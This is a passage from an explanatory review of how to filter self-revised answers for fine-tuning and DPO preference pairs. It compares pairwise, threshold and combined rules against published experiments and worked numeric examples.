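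Improving the preferred answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points, and widening the gaps added 0.8 to 1.4. Improving the preferred answers also raised scores on three other benchmarks, though by less. Widening the gaps changed those scores by less than a point and slightly lowered the ones on GSM8K.

Both papers could be right if the gap only has to be large enough. Geng and colleagues found that gains level off above a certain gap, and Pan and colleagues may have tested only gaps above that point. Their scores come from a different reward model, so 1.34 on their scale can't be compared with 0.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. Pan and colleagues also accept that DPO learns little when the two kinds of answer are nearly identical.

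*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, reports a case of this problem. Its developers tried to improve an older preference dataset by generating the answers with better models, but the new data worked no better than the old. They think the answers were all so good that they didn't differ meaningfully. When they increased the contrast between answers, the new pairs worked clearly better than the old ones.

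The papers' findings still conflict once the gap is wide enough. Geng and colleagues found that improving the preferred answers helped little once they matched the level of the model being trained. Pan and colleagues saw steady gains, but some of their preferred answers may have been below that level, where both groups would expect quality to matter. Pan and colleagues also saw their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how much a judge likes the answers, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, many of which test knowledge and mathematics.

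Even if Pan and colleagues are right, their results don't clearly favour a threshold. In their first test, they improved the preferred answers while keeping the prompts the same. A threshold raises the average largely by keeping more revisions from easier prompts. In the variance model, the revisions it keeps score 0.80 above the average, of which 0.59 comes from easier prompts and 0.21 from better answers to the same prompt. The pairwise rule's revisions score 0.29 above their prompts' averages, so the pairwise rule does slightly better on the measure that Pan and colleagues varied.

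#### When the rejected answer is the model's own

Pan and colleagues also derive the model that DPO would produce if training reached the lowest possible loss. Let π_ref be the probability that the model gives to an answer before training, and let π_w and π_l be the probabilities of that answer among the preferred and rejected answers. The trained model's probability is then proportional to

π_ref · (π_w / π_l)^(1/β).

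The setting β controls how far training can move the model, and smaller values allow more movement. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as the common range.

When the rejected answer in a self-revision pair is the model's own original, π_l is close to π_ref. At β = 1 the two cancel and leave π_w, so DPO teaches the model to write like its revisions, just as fine-tuning on them would. At smaller values of β, DPO amplifies the differences between originals and revisions. Suppose 50% of originals and 60% of revisions end with a caution, and they are otherwise the same. At β = 1, the trained model adds a caution 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds of a caution are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it adds one 98% of the time.

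The formula accounts for both kinds of result. Pan and colleagues emphasize that the preferred answers limit what the model can learn, while the bold headings show how far it can overshoot them. Real training usually stops before the lowest loss. The derivation also assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent, but a revision depends on its original, and the pairwise rule makes the rejected answers weaker than the model's typical output. For these reasons, the 98% indicates only the direction of the effect.

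### The case for the combined rule

In the variance model, the combined rule gives the highest average score and the largest average gain of the three rules. A developer can use the revisions this rule keeps for both fine-tuning and preference pairs without filtering again.

Requiring revisions to pass both tests may also let fewer mistakes through. Suppose half the revisions are good and should pass both tests, and the other half are bad and should fail both. Each test passes 80% of the good revisions and 30% of the bad ones. With one test, 73% of the kept revisions are good. If the tests' errors are independent, using both raises that to 88% but keeps only 64% of the good revisions instead of 80%.

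Song and colleagues offer some indirect support. They had models check their own mathematics answers in three ways and kept only the answers that passed every check. For Qwen-2 72B, each check alone raised the accuracy of the kept answers by 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and all three together raised it by 3.7. Stricter filtering alone probably doesn't explain the larger gain, because they had already chosen the best-performing threshold for each separate check. For the smallest model, however, one check alone raised accuracy by 3.4 points, slightly more than the 3.1 from all three together.

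Each of these checks evaluated one answer at a time, and none compared a revision with its original. A comparison and a fixed score may share errors that Song and colleagues' checks did not share. For example, if the judge rates confident prose more highly, a confident but wrong revision can pass both tests.

The combined rule's main drawback is that it discards most revisions, keeping 31% in the variance model and one out of six in the example. It also skews the dataset towards easy prompts almost as much as the threshold rule does, so it doesn't solve the problem that Tong and colleagues identified.

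A fine-tuning pipeline can avoid part of this loss. Prompts B and E fail the combined rule because their originals were already excellent. If the pipeline drops rejected prompts, it loses those answers, and if it restores every original, it also brings back the poor ones from A, D and F. It can instead test the originals against the same threshold and keep those that pass. In the example, this yields answers scoring 8, 8 and 9, and their mean of 8.33 is better than the threshold rule's 8.17 for the same number of prompts. If the pipeline already scores both versions, this needs no extra judge calls.

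For preference pairs, the developer can set the threshold lower. The comparison already removes revisions that are worse than the originals, so the threshold only has to exclude those too poor to imitate. Geng and colleagues' results suggest a threshold a little below the model's usual quality. At τ = 6, the combined rule would also keep prompt F, whose revision scored two points higher than the original. Pan and colleagues' results suggest a higher threshold, so developers would need to test this on their own model.

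### No direct test of the two rules

No published experiment appears to train the same model on the same revisions, filtered once by comparison with the original and once by a fixed score. One may exist, since papers describe such filters under many names. The selection experiments by Cayir, Li and their colleagues tested comparison but didn't include a fixed score to compare it against.

*Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) comes fairly close to testing these two rules against each other. It compares models fine-tuned on half of a dataset, with the other half discarded by a score from 1 to 5, by an estimate of confidence in each answer, or at random. Filtering by confidence matched or beat the other two methods on every dataset. But both scoring methods scored each answer on its own and kept a fixed share of them, and the answers were not self-revisions.

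The accuracy tests in the previous section don't show which rule trains a better model, because a more accurate judge doesn't always produce one. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on a judge's judgments, which were either true-or-false verdicts on each criterion or ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, even though that judge's ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts did.

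Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that ratings helped because they separated answers that had received the same true-or-false verdict. Reinforcement learning uses those differences directly, while fine-tuning on filtered answers uses only the decision to keep or reject, so ratings might not help a filter in the same way. Neither format involved comparing answers with each other.

A direct test would need more than two training runs. The rules keep different numbers of revisions from different prompts, so the experiment should match dataset sizes and, in some runs, the mix of prompts. It should use both fallbacks, since the six-prompt example gives opposite results for them. It would also need a model trained on unfiltered revisions. Two of Song and colleagues' models improved more after training than could be attributed to their filter, because fine-tuning had also taught them to put answers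 in the required format. Without an unfiltered run, an experimenter could credit such a gain to the filter.
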